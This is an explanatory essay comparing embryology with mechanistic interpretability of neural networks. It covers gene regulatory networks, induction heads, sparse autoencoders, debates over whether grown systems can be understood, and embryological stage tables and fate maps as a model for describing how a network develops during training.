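# What the history of embryology suggests about interpreting trained neural networks

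## How embryos develop and how neural networks are trained

Embryology is the study of how an animal forms from a fertilised egg. Interpretability researchers examine the internals of a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, to learn how it produces its outputs. Nobody specified the parts of either system. Developers do design the process that trains a network, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that they almost never understand the mechanisms that result. Embryologists have been looking for the causes of development since the 1880s, while interpretability research is little more than a decade old. The history of embryology therefore offers interpretability researchers evidence on whether people can understand systems that nobody designed.

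Sharkey and colleagues take understanding a network to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. The same test works for embryos. Someone who understands how a wing forms should be able to predict what grows if a particular signal never arrives, and a complete set of drawings of normal wings would not be enough for that.

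### Embryos

An animal starts as one cell, which divides into two, then four, and so on. A mouse grows from a fertilised egg into a pup of more than 500 million cells in three weeks, according to *A single-cell time-lapse of mouse prenatal development from gastrula to birth* (Qiu, Martin and colleagues, 2024). Division alone would produce only a heap of identical cells. The standard textbook *Molecular Biology of the Cell* (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002) lists three other processes that happen at the same time: cells specialise, influence their neighbours, and move. In almost all animals, for example, part of the early embryo's outer sheet of cells tucks inward to form the beginnings of a gut. Each cell acts on its own copy of the genes and on the conditions it meets, without a central controller.

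That copy is, with few exceptions, the same in every cell. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most of the genes that matter here carry the information for making a protein. To use such a gene, a cell copies it into a related molecule, RNA, and builds the protein from the RNA. Biologists call this gene expression, and the cells of one body differ mainly in which genes they express. Every cell has the gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, but only red blood cells contain the protein (Gilbert, 2000, *Developmental Biology*).

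Biologists once suspected a simpler explanation, that a cell loses the genes it does not need as it specialises. Experiments on frogs ruled this out. Researchers took the nucleus, the compartment that holds the DNA, from a fully specialised frog cell and injected it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The egg could develop into a normal tadpole with the full range of cell types, so the specialised cell must have kept all the important genes. (Alberts and colleagues mention a few real exceptions, chiefly in the immune system, where some cells do rearrange their DNA.)

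For most genes, a cell controls expression mainly at the first step, when the gene is copied into RNA. Proteins called transcription factors do this by attaching to particular sites on DNA and switching genes on or off. *Targeting Transcription Factors for Cancer Treatment* estimates that humans have about 1,500 of them. A single gene may have dozens of control sites scattered through the DNA around it, each of which binds a particular combination of proteins, so whether the gene is active usually depends on several transcription factors at once.

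Transcription factors are proteins too, so cells make them from genes, and other transcription factors control those genes. One factor may switch on a second, which shuts off a third. The whole set of these controls, with the direction and sign of each, is a gene regulatory network. The factors present in a cell now determine which ones it will make later, so the network carries the cell from one state to the next. The network also gives cells a kind of memory. A muscle cell retains a record of signals that its ancestors received in the early embryo, so it stays muscle without continued signals from its surroundings.

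Two sister cells can become different even though they have the same genes and the same rules for using them. Sometimes the parent cell divides unevenly, and one daughter gets more of some important molecule. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 1 Summary*, from a textbook's companion site, gives the roundworm *C. elegans* as the standard case. Transcription factors are already unevenly distributed in the worm's egg, so division gives each early cell a different mix.

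Much more often, the difference comes from outside the cell. In a group of cells with the same potential, a signal from elsewhere reaches only the nearest cells, which then switch on different genes. Neighbouring cells that start out alike can also make each other different. Each sends a signal that inhibits the others from specialising, and the cell that sends the most specialises while its neighbours do not.

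Embryos do all this with surprisingly few kinds of signal. *Signaling Pathways in Embryonic Development* (Sanz-Ezquerro, Münsterberg and Stricker, 2017) lists five pathways among the most important, and embryos use them repeatedly at different times and places, with different results. The effect of a signal depends on the cell that receives it, in adult tissues as well as in embryos. Alberts and colleagues describe a hormone that raises production of a certain enzyme in liver cells and lowers it in fat cells, so its effect cannot be worked out from the hormone alone.

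### Neural networks

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. For a language model, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the small model that Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied in *Embryology of a Language Model*, "wavelength" is three tokens, "wa", "vel" and "ength". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these numbers in a series of layers, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they hold everything the model has learned. Wang and colleagues' model has about three million weights, and large models have billions.

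Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. To improve them, developers need a measure of how wrong the predictions are, which they call the loss. For a language model it is usually

L(w) = the average of −log p(y | x, w)

where x is the text so far, y is the token that actually came next, w is the full set of weights, and p is the probability that the model gave to y. Wang and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. If it gave every token an equal chance, its loss would be the natural logarithm of 5,000, or about 8.5. Giving the right token a probability of one half brings the loss on that token down to 0.69, and complete confidence in the right token brings it to zero.

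Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The training program runs the network on a batch of text and calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The procedure then repeats with another batch. Wang and colleagues' model went through 50,000 such steps. The slopes are only estimates because each batch is a random sample of the training text, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. The procedure adjusts the weights only to lower the loss, whether or not a person could make sense of the result.

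The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". The line adapts a famous remark about evolution by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, and Saphra thinks evolutionary biology is the better model for interpretability. Her view has some merit, because an embryo's genes stay the same while its body grows, whereas training rewrites a network's weights, which looks more like what natural selection does to a species' genes over many generations. But a training run is also the continuous history of one individual, from a formless start to a working structure, and in that respect it resembles development. This similarity between two processes of growth does not mean that each part of a cell has a counterpart in a network.

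Most current language models are transformers, whose distinctive component is the attention head. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, it gives that token and each earlier token a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to one, and combines information from them in proportion to their shares. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large share. Wang and colleagues' model has two layers of eight heads each, which is about as simple as a working transformer gets. Ordinary transformers have many more layers, and they also have blocks between the heads that process each token separately.

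The best-known behavior that heads learn is a kind of copying. If a text contains "the cat" and later reaches "the" again, an induction head helps the model predict "cat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "cat" includes the information that "the" came just before. When the model reaches the second "the", the later head, which is the induction head proper, uses that information to attend to "cat" and raises the probability of "cat" as the next token. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a single layer could not do this, because "cat" and the second "the" have no information in common until the earlier head has copied it.

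The mechanism doesn't depend on knowing anything about cats, and it also works on random strings of tokens. Wang and colleagues count a repeated pair as an induction pattern only when the second token rarely follows the first in ordinary text, so that general word statistics would not predict it. The heads involved are ordinary attention heads that acquire this behaviour during standard training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights. Induction probably involves more than copying single tokens, since Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found related heads that copy whole words even when a word spans several tokens.

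The two cooperating heads form a circuit, a set of connected network components that together carry out a task. Researchers also look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that represent something recognisable. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that a single neuron (one unit of the network) tends to respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature, and that attention heads do too.

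A sparse autoencoder, one way around the problem, is an auxiliary network trained to split a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he runs, used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One represented genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would make 30 million a small fraction of the total. Features can also form circuits. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

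Most of this work examines networks after training has finished. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to studying the anatomy of a mature organism, and compares only research on how the mechanisms form to embryology. That research depends on checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved at particular moments in training. Researchers can load a checkpoint and experiment on it as often as they like. Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints from steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. The induction circuit had not formed at step 900 but was in place by step 17,500.

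Researchers can also repeat the whole training run with a different seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training text. The design and the data stay the same. Wang and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their seed, so they could check whether a structure they saw in one also appeared in the others.

### Embryology since the nineteenth century

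For most of the nineteenth century, embryologists described and compared the embryos of different species, using steadily better methods of staining and slicing tissue. *Vitalism, Holism, and Metaphorical Dynamics of Hans Spemann's "Organizer"* recounts how Wilhelm Roux and Hans Driesch turned to mechanical causes in the 1880s. The experimental tradition they began led in 1924 to the organizer, a piece of a newt embryo that can set off a second body when grafted into another embryo. Descriptive work continued alongside the experiments well into the twentieth century. Genetics had touched on development early, but the great accumulation of results came in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Stern (2022) in *Reflections on the past, present and future of developmental biology*. It followed the arrival in the 1970s and 1980s of molecular techniques, a systematic search for fruit-fly mutants and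 a full record of cell descent in *C. elegans*. In the 2000s biologists began to assemble the controls among genes into network models, most extensively for the sea urchin. Martik, Lyons and McClay (2016), in *Developmental gene regulatory networks in sea urchins*, credit this effort above all to Eric Davidson's laboratory. Since 2017 many groups have measured gene expression cell by cell across whole embryos. By 2026 this work had reached human embryos from about four to eight weeks after conception, in an atlas that Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Charting human organogenesis across the Carnegie stages from a whole-embryo perspective* as the most comprehensive yet for that period.

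## The argument that what is grown can be understood

The case for comparing embryos with trained networks starts from the fact that both grow. Amodei credits Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the first people to study circuits, with the saying that AI systems "are grown more than they are built". A gardener who chooses a species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis controls roughly where it grows but not its exact shape. Developers likewise choose a network's architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers), the broad kind of data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms inside the network form during training.

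A system is grown rather than designed if its parts form as it develops from something much simpler, and nobody specifies those parts in advance.

Growth differs from evolution, which changes a population over many generations through variation and selection. A single embryo does not evolve, although its genes are a product of evolution.

Growth also differs from learning, in which a system gains information from examples or experience. When a statistician fits a straight line to data, the data determine the line's slope and height, but the statistician chose beforehand to use a line. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) contrast such classical models, whose structure people supply, with large networks, which start unorganised and acquire structure as they train. A trained network therefore both grows and learns, while an embryo forms limbs without learning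 from examples of them.

In self-assembly, parts arrange themselves through their physical interactions, as water molecules do in a snowflake. Embryos rely heavily on this. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that genes do not have to encode the physics of protein folding or membrane tension, because that physics operates in the cell anyway. A network in training doesn't self-assemble, since the training program sets the change to every weight.

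People may or may not be able to understand a system that was grown. Amodei lists snowflakes, economies and the development of the human brain as things people understand in principle but not in detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same premise, that AIs are grown, as a warning in *Resources for Chapter 2*, the online companion to the "Grown, Not Crafted" chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs break many of the assumptions people make about human inventions.

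### Training as evolution, or as the growth of one embryo

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah mostly compares training to evolution and a trained model to an organism. The training data determine the selection pressures, and interpretability researchers resemble early anatomists cutting open an alien animal. Part of the comparison's appeal is that both processes can reach the same result independently. Bats and dolphins each evolved echolocation, and separately trained networks often form the same features. Olah also suggests that circuits compete. If two do similar work and one does it better, strengthening the weaker one no longer lowers the loss much, and another circuit eventually takes over its neurons. He calls the essay a rough note and warns that he might not stand by it.

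Saphra makes a similar argument in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She expects some structures in a trained network to be leftovers, like the human tailbone, so she argues for studying training as well as the finished network. She grants that stochastic gradient descent is not literally evolution. Natural selection needs many organisms, some of which reproduce more than others, whereas gradient descent works on a single network.

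Other writers reject using evolution to forecast AI progress. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the sudden growth in human capabilities had causes peculiar to evolution, so it gives no reason to expect a similar jump during AI training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes instead compares the human genome to the code that trains a model, learning within one lifetime to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. In this comparison, engineers play the role of evolution because they write the code.

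Byrnes compares training to what happens within a single life, while Wang and colleagues compare it to development before birth. They treat a token in its context, such as the second "cat" in "the cat ... the cat", as the counterpart of a cell. For each token they calculate 16 numbers, one for each attention head in their model. To get the number for a head, they make small random changes to its weights and see whether the changes that harm the model's predictions overall harm its prediction of that token by more or less than average. These 16 numbers stand in for gene expression, because tokens differ in which of the shared heads matter for predicting them, just as cells differ in which of their shared genes they use.

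The comparison of tokens to cells and heads to genes is loose. Cells are parts of an embryo, whereas tokens come from outside the network, and heads change during training while genes do not. Wang and colleagues borrow from biology a way of analysing a large table. Biologists measure many genes in many cells and look for genes that rise and fall together, and Wang and colleagues do the same with heads and tokens. This can work well even if embryonic development and training share no mechanism.

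The argument from embryology depends on training roughly resembling the development of an individual, because embryologists learned by watching, damaging and tracing individual embryos as they grew. If training resembled only evolution, the relevant evidence would be the history of evolutionary biology. The two comparisons are compatible, and Olah himself remarks that following a network through training gives a kind of developmental anatomy.

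### What would play the genome

An embryo grows from a genome, its complete set of DNA, so something in training ought to have the same role.

Olah pairs the weights with DNA. Mitchell and Cheney make a detailed case for a similar comparison, starting from biology. They compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. (Sparse autoencoders are a related type with a wide middle layer.) An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses can produce new horses from a short list of numbers. A genome is too small to specify the position and type of every cell, and Mitchell and Cheney think it works like that short list. In their analogy, evolution compresses the information and development unpacks it into a body.

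But this account compares training to evolution, and a finished network producing an output to an embryo's growth. It therefore doesn't support comparing training itself to an embryo's growth. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge the difficulty, noting that each new network starts from random weights, while each new animal inherits a genome already shaped by evolution.

A network's architecture stays the same throughout a training run, as a genome does while an embryo develops. But the architecture determines little about what the network learns, since the same transformer design can learn English or computer code depending on the text it is trained on.

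Much more of the specific content comes from the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a model, and that models tend to learn the more prominent patterns first. For example, small language models learn which word commonly follows which before they learn induction. But the data do not fully determine the structure, because many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well and behave differently on new inputs.

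The paper illustrates how this might happen with a result about Bayesian learning, an idealised procedure that weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. With n training examples, such a learner approximately favours the type of solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, and a more accurate one has λ = 20 and a loss that is lower by 0.01. The simple solution wins until n reaches about 9,100, and after that the accurate one wins. The same source of data can therefore favour different structures depending on how much of it the learner has seen. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, although the theory has been a useful guide to it in experiments. The paper's title compares data to food, and that may be the better analogy, since a network takes in data all through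 its growth.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) focus on the training code in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers understand the code well enough to teach it to students, but nobody understands the weights that well. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that brains are similar. Human DNA can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that is redundant, so the rules that build a brain may be far simpler than its finished wiring.

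Training code does resemble a genome in being compact, in existing before growth starts and in staying the same throughout. What it lacks is specific information about the outcome. Lillicrap and Kording say that most of this information comes from the world, and their example is balloons. An adult knows that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, and no short rule generates these facts. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the same problem for anyone who hopes to explain a network by its architecture, its objective and its learning rule. The training set would have to be part of the explanation too, and it is enormous. (The review does hold out hope for shorter descriptions, since only certain sets of weights work well.)

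It is also possible that trained neural networks have no counterpart to the genome. An article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes a genome, and the millions of years of evolution behind it, as what AI programs such as GPT-3 are missing.

In training, the genome's role seems best described as divided between the code and architecture, which supply the fixed rules, and the data, which supply most of the specific content. This makes some embryology experiments harder to copy than others. A geneticist can disable one gene from the start and see what goes wrong in the body, but no single change to the code, the data or the weights is quite equivalent. Removing a part from the growing system is easier to copy, because that experiment doesn't depend on what corresponds to the genome.

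### The premises

With training in the place of one embryo's development, the argument goes like this:

1. Embryos are grown.
2. Biologists understand how embryos develop, in the sense that they can use knowledge of mechanisms to predict or control what happens.
3. The methods that gave biologists this understanding are available for trained networks.
4. Trained networks share the properties of embryos that made those methods work.

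Therefore, people can understand trained networks in the same sense.

Embryos are grown by definition, so even a modest understanding of them is enough to refute the view that people can never understand anything that grew. It does not show that trained neural networks can also be understood.

The claim that what is grown can be understood needs evidence that biologists can predict what happens in cases they have not seen. Embryologists can make such predictions for some parts of development but not others, and only the parts they can predict support the argument.

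Interpretability researchers have better access to their subject than any embryologist had. Lillicrap and Kording observe that researchers have all the information about a trained network and can run any experiment they like on it. In practice, this depends on where a researcher works. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that companies rarely give outsiders checkpoints from the middle of training, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.

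Most of the dispute is about whether networks share the properties that made embryos understandable. Good access is no use if nobody can interpret the results of the experiments. Cutting a piece out of an embryo is informative because embryos of one species develop in much the same way each time, and because the damage often has specific effects. A finding about one cell also tends to hold for other cells of its type, so biologists don't have to study every cell separately.

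Networks have some of this regularity. Wang and colleagues' four models developed a very similar overall organisation, although different heads handled induction in different models. A common worry is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah likens this to pleiotropy, in which a single gene has several unrelated effects. Pleiotropy made genetics harder but did not stop it, so neurons with several roles are not enough to invalidate the comparison with embryology.

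Even if every premise holds, the argument extends from one kind of grown system to another, and embryos may be a favorable example. Someone who started from economies or the adult brain would be less hopeful about understanding trained networks.

### The engineer's refusal, and the genes of a bacterium

Many people expect a system to be hard to understand if nobody designed it to be clear. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth tells a story about this in a 2019 book review. A biologist had produced an electronic circuit with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies a design at random and keeps the versions that perform best. The biologist asked a colleague in electrical engineering what the circuit did, but the colleague refused to analyse it "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". The biologist thought all of biology had this problem. People could take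 an organism apart or simulate it, but they had no reason to expect any deeper understanding.

The circuit in the story evolved rather than grew, but the engineer's reason would apply equally to an embryo or a neural network. Wentworth used to accept it in both cases. He changed his mind largely because of the book he was reviewing, Uri Alon's *An Introduction to Systems Biology*.

Alon analyses part of the gene regulatory network of the bacterium *E. coli*, with 424 nodes, which stand for genes, and 519 connections. He asks which patterns of connection appear more often than they would by chance. Call the number of genes N and the number of connections E. If the connections fell at random, any particular one would exist with a probability of E/N². A gene can connect to itself in only one way, so the expected number of self-regulating genes is

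N × E/N² = E/N ≈ 1.2

The real network has 40 self-regulating genes. Each makes a transcription factor that acts on the gene itself. This can adjust how fast the cell responds. For example, if the protein represses its own gene, the cell can start production at a high rate and cut it back once there is enough, so it reaches the right level sooner than it would with slow, steady production.

The other pattern, the feed-forward loop, involves three genes. The first controls the second, and both of them control the third. There are about N³ ways to choose three genes in order, and the loop needs three connections, so chance predicts

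N³ × (E/N²)³ = (E/N)³ ≈ 1.7

The real network has 42. Random networks vary by only about 1.1 around the first prediction and 1.3 around the second, so chance cannot explain either count.

A feed-forward loop can filter out brief signals. Suppose the third gene switches on only when the products of the first two are both present. A short burst of activity in the first gene ends before enough of the second gene's product has built up, so the third gene stays off. A longer burst switches it on. If the second gene instead represses the third, the loop produces a pulse, because the third gene switches on at once and then shuts down as the repressor accumulates. Each of the three connections can activate or repress, which makes eight versions of the loop, and two account for 80% of the loops in *E. coli*.

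Wentworth thinks the same designs recur because cells have to work despite random variation in their own molecules, and few designs can do that. For example, a cell may have to measure a signal outside itself even though its number of receptors varies by chance. With a simple detector, 20% more receptors would make the signal look 20% stronger. In many real systems, the receptor both activates and deactivates a messenger molecule inside the cell, at rates that depend on whether the receptor has caught the signal. Extra receptors speed up both reactions equally, so they don't change the final level of active messenger. Wentworth reports a similar result for embryos. Researchers searched by brute force for chemical systems that could lay out tissue reliably, and the few that worked all used much the same mechanism.

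The comparison with random networks is weak evidence on its own, since any network that does something useful will differ from a random one. The stronger evidence is that people can say what the patterns do. But this evidence comes from a bacterium, which has no embryo, although Wentworth notes that most of the same patterns are common in the networks that control development. The bacterial network is also very sparse, with 519 of almost 180,000 possible connections, whereas neural networks are not sparse by default. Olah found some of the same patterns in networks that classify images, but he warns that the usual methods for finding them assume sparse connections.

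Readers of the review raised a different objection, that a textbook contains only the mechanisms biologists have worked out. Its examples could all be clear even if most of biology were opaque. The counts from *E. coli* avoid part of this problem because they cover a whole network rather than selected examples. But another reader pointed out that the network contains only the connections biologists have detected, and complicated ones are harder to detect.

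Wentworth replied that some systems will remain unexplained until biology is finished, and that this does not make them opaque. He accepts that opaque systems exist, and cites cryptography. People can show that a system is not opaque by understanding it, but they can never be certain that a system is opaque. Failed attempts to understand it are evidence of opacity, and how strong that evidence is depends on who tried and how hard. Wentworth added that he had declared many systems in several fields beyond human understanding, and had mostly been wrong.

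This is a reasonable answer, but it narrows the argument. The textbook can make people more optimistic about evolved and grown systems in general. For a particular system, though, Wentworth agrees that the main evidence of opacity is whether people have tried to understand it and failed.

### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that attempts to trace a neural network's behaviour to specific neurons and circuits have failed. One example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that such maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but those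 components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind also gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after a simpler method beat them at detecting harmful intent.

The company is still working on interpretability. In December 2025 it released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was becoming very hard and needed new techniques, perhaps ones based on interpretability. These examples show that people want interpretability to work, but they don't show that it does.

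Hendrycks and Hiscott also make a theoretical argument, which would apply even if the results had been better. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation that a person could grasp would have to be very short, perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, or a billionth of a terabyte. If so short an explanation could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. A summary could still cover the typical cases, but it would leave out the unusual ones, where many of the dangers are.

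Lillicrap and Kording make the argument more precise by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Go has no known short set of rules for playing well, and any short list would leave out rules that still matter a great deal. They expect a network that copes with the real world to be more like Go. They also doubt that an intermediate level of description will help. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and keep no long record of their past. But each cell in a brain may be unique, with a history going back to the animal's birth.

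Developmental biologists cannot explain a whole mouse in one paragraph, and they do not try. They explain particular processes, such as how certain cells become muscle or how neighbouring cells come to differ, and look up the rest when they need it. The induction circuit in language models has a similarly short explanation, which describes how the copying works without listing the words a model might copy. A terabyte of weights could have many such explanations, each for a different question, even if no short explanation covers the whole network.

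A system can have a short description and still need all its parts. A genome is much shorter than a list of every cell in the body, but the animal still needs the cells. But biologists can read the embryo's compact description, whereas the corresponding description of a network would have to include its training data.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down. They rightly point out that meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air and that biologists would make no progress by starting from subatomic particles. But embryologists found their explanations at an intermediate level, among genes and cells, which are far larger than atoms and far smaller than an animal. Cells of the same type are also similar enough for a finding about one to apply to others, so they resemble the atoms of a gas more closely than the brain cells in Lillicrap and Kording's argument do. Researchers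 who study features and circuits are trying to find a comparable level in networks. Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred method and sparse autoencoders are both used to study patterns of activity across many neurons, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

Biologists had parts with clear boundaries to study, and interpretability researchers may not. A cell has a membrane, and people could see cells under a microscope long before they knew how cells worked. A feature has no such boundary, and researchers need another trained network to pick it out. If features depend more on that second network than on the model being studied, neural networks may lack the kind of middle level that made embryology possible.

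Embryology has less to offer on unusual cases. Its explanations mostly cover the normal course of development, and Mitchell and Cheney note that even genetically identical animals in nearly identical conditions turn out slightly different. Biologists have traced many malformations to their causes, but usually after someone had seen the malformation. Safety researchers, however, want to find a model's rare dangerous behaviour before it happens.

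## Describing normal development before explaining it

Embryologists can recognise a malformation only if they know what a normal embryo looks like at the same stage. Karl Ernst von Baer published the most influential early comparisons of vertebrate embryos in 1828. He observed that they look most alike at the start and then diverge, and that features common to a large group appear before those of a particular species. A chick embryo, for example, is recognisable as a vertebrate before it is recognisable as a bird. Von Baer admitted that he had forgotten to label two small embryos preserved in alcohol and could no longer tell whether they were lizards, birds or mammals. His rule described the order in which features appear but did not explain what produces it.

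### Stage tables and fate maps

Anyone comparing two embryos has to know that they are at the same stage, and age is a poor guide to stage. Embryos of *Xenopus*, an African frog common in laboratories, develop faster in warmer water, so two embryos of the same age from different laboratories may look quite different. *Normal Table of Xenopus development* gives this as the reason age alone cannot standardise experiments.

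Embryologists instead defined stages mainly by appearance, and published drawings and tables of them. The Freiburg anatomist Franz Keibel edited an early set that ran to 16 volumes between 1897 and 1938, according to *A history of normal plates, tables and stages in vertebrate embryology* (2007). In 1914 Franklin Mall sorted 266 human embryos into 14 stages. The modern Carnegie stages of human development are named after the collection he founded. Their definitions include age and length, but these count for less than form because they vary too much, according to *Discrepancies in Embryonic Staging*. The standard table for the frog *Xenopus*, published in 1956, was the work of 28 specialists from nine countries.

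Suppose a researcher adds a chemical to the water, and two days later the tadpoles have unusually small eyes. The chemical may have damaged the eyes or slowed the whole embryo's development. The researcher can use a stage table to check whether the rest of the tadpole also matches an earlier stage. If it does, the eyes are probably just delayed. *The Zahn drawings*, which adds new pictures to the *Xenopus* series, lists detecting the effects of manipulation as one of the main uses of such drawings.

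A stage table shows what the whole embryo looks like, but not which part of an early embryo turns into which part of the body. This is hard to see because cells move so much. The Swiss anatomist Wilhelm His was the first to study embryos by embedding them in paraffin, cutting them into a complete series of slices and building three-dimensional models (Richardson and Keuck 2022, *The revolutionary developmental biology of Wilhelm His, Sr*). He also mapped which regions would form which organs, but by reasoning, without marking any cells.

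In the 1920s Walter Vogt pressed small pieces of agar soaked in harmless dye against the surface of newt and frog embryos, then watched where the coloured patches moved. By combining results from many embryos, he could draw a fate map, a diagram of the early embryo that labels each region with what it normally becomes.

Experimenters needed fate maps to interpret their results. If someone cuts a small region out of an embryo and the tadpole has no eye, the region may have been the tissue that forms the eye. But if the fate map shows that the region normally becomes something else, the eye must have depended on it in some other way, perhaps through a signal. Transplants require the same knowledge, since nobody can tell that a graft has developed differently without knowing what it would have become. A fate map shows only what cells become in an undisturbed embryo, and the same cells might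 be able to become many other things.

Errors in the fate map can affect how people understand later experiments. Between 2000 and 2006, M. C. Lane and M. D. Sheets labelled single cells in 32-cell frog embryos and followed them to later stages than other researchers had. They concluded that the direction everyone called back-to-belly on the map was really head-to-tail. According to *On the nature and function of organizers*, most researchers have ignored this work or treated it as a footnote, even though they still use the fate map to interpret the genes involved.

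### Haeckel's replay of evolution

Ernst Haeckel, a zoologist at Jena, used comparisons like von Baer's to support a bolder theory. According to his biogenetic law of 1866, an embryo's development is a short and rapid replay of its species' evolution. One of his examples was the clefts in the neck of the human embryo, which look like gill slits. On von Baer's view, they show that a human embryo resembles a fish embryo, while on Haeckel's, at least as the biologist Stephen Jay Gould understood it, they are the gill slits of an adult ancestor. Both theories predict fish-like shapes early on and human ones later, so a row of embryo drawings cannot show which is right.

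Haeckel knew that embryos did not simply replay their species' ancestry. He used the alphabet to illustrate this, as Richardson and Keuck (2002) point out in *Haeckel's ABC of evolution and development*. If a species' ancestors are A, B, C, D and so on, its embryo might pass through only A, B, F and H, and sometimes a Greek letter would replace a Latin one. Haeckel attributed such changes to the embryo's adaptation to its own circumstances. He was right that embryos vary, but he allowed so many exceptions that almost any sequence could count as a replay.

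Some of his pictures were also unreliable. In an 1868 book he used the same woodcut for the embryos of a dog, a chick and a turtle, so even the irregularities in the row of body segments matched. Richardson and Keuck think some attacks on his drawings were unfair, though, and they report modern support for the law when it is applied to single traits. The law is wrong when it is taken to mean that whole embryos repeat the forms of whole ancestors.

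Accurate drawings would not have favoured Haeckel's theory over von Baer's, since they would have fitted both equally well. Around the end of the century, Keibel and others returned to Haeckel's questions with His's more careful methods. According to *An embryological empire*, they hoped for more complex evidence of evolution than Haeckel's generalisations allowed. Meanwhile Roux and Driesch, whom Haeckel had trained or mentored, turned to experiments.

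### Pictures of a language model's development

Wang and colleagues set out to describe the normal development of a neural network. Their small transformer has about three million weights. They call the 16 numbers that they calculate for each token, one per attention head, its susceptibilities. Each compares the head's effect on that token with its effect on text in general. Leaving out a technical device that holds the weights outside the head fixed, the formula is

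χ = −Cov[ L(w) − L(w\*), ℓ(w) − L(w) ]

where w\* is the trained weights, w is the weights after a small random change, L is the average loss over all text, and ℓ is the loss on the one token. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The calculation uses many random changes, and those that raise the average loss a lot are much less likely to be included.

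Suppose that three changes to an induction head raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. They raise the loss on the second "cat" in "the cat ... the cat" by 0, 0.4 and 0.8, because predicting this token depends heavily on the head. Subtracting the average increases leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.6. These differences have a covariance of 0.02 with the average loss, so the susceptibility is −0.02. A negative value means that the head helps to predict the token, and Wang and colleagues say the head "expresses" it. They interpret a positive value as the head suppressing the token. But because the formula subtracts the average loss, a head can also have a positive value for a token it helps to predict, if it helps to predict other tokens more.

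Wang and colleagues calculated these numbers for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including computer code, legal opinions and emails. Each token is a point in 16-dimensional space. They drew the points with UMAP, a program that biologists often use on gene expression data. UMAP found each point's 45 nearest neighbours, then arranged all the points in fewer dimensions so that neighbours stayed close together. The published pictures are flat views of the result.

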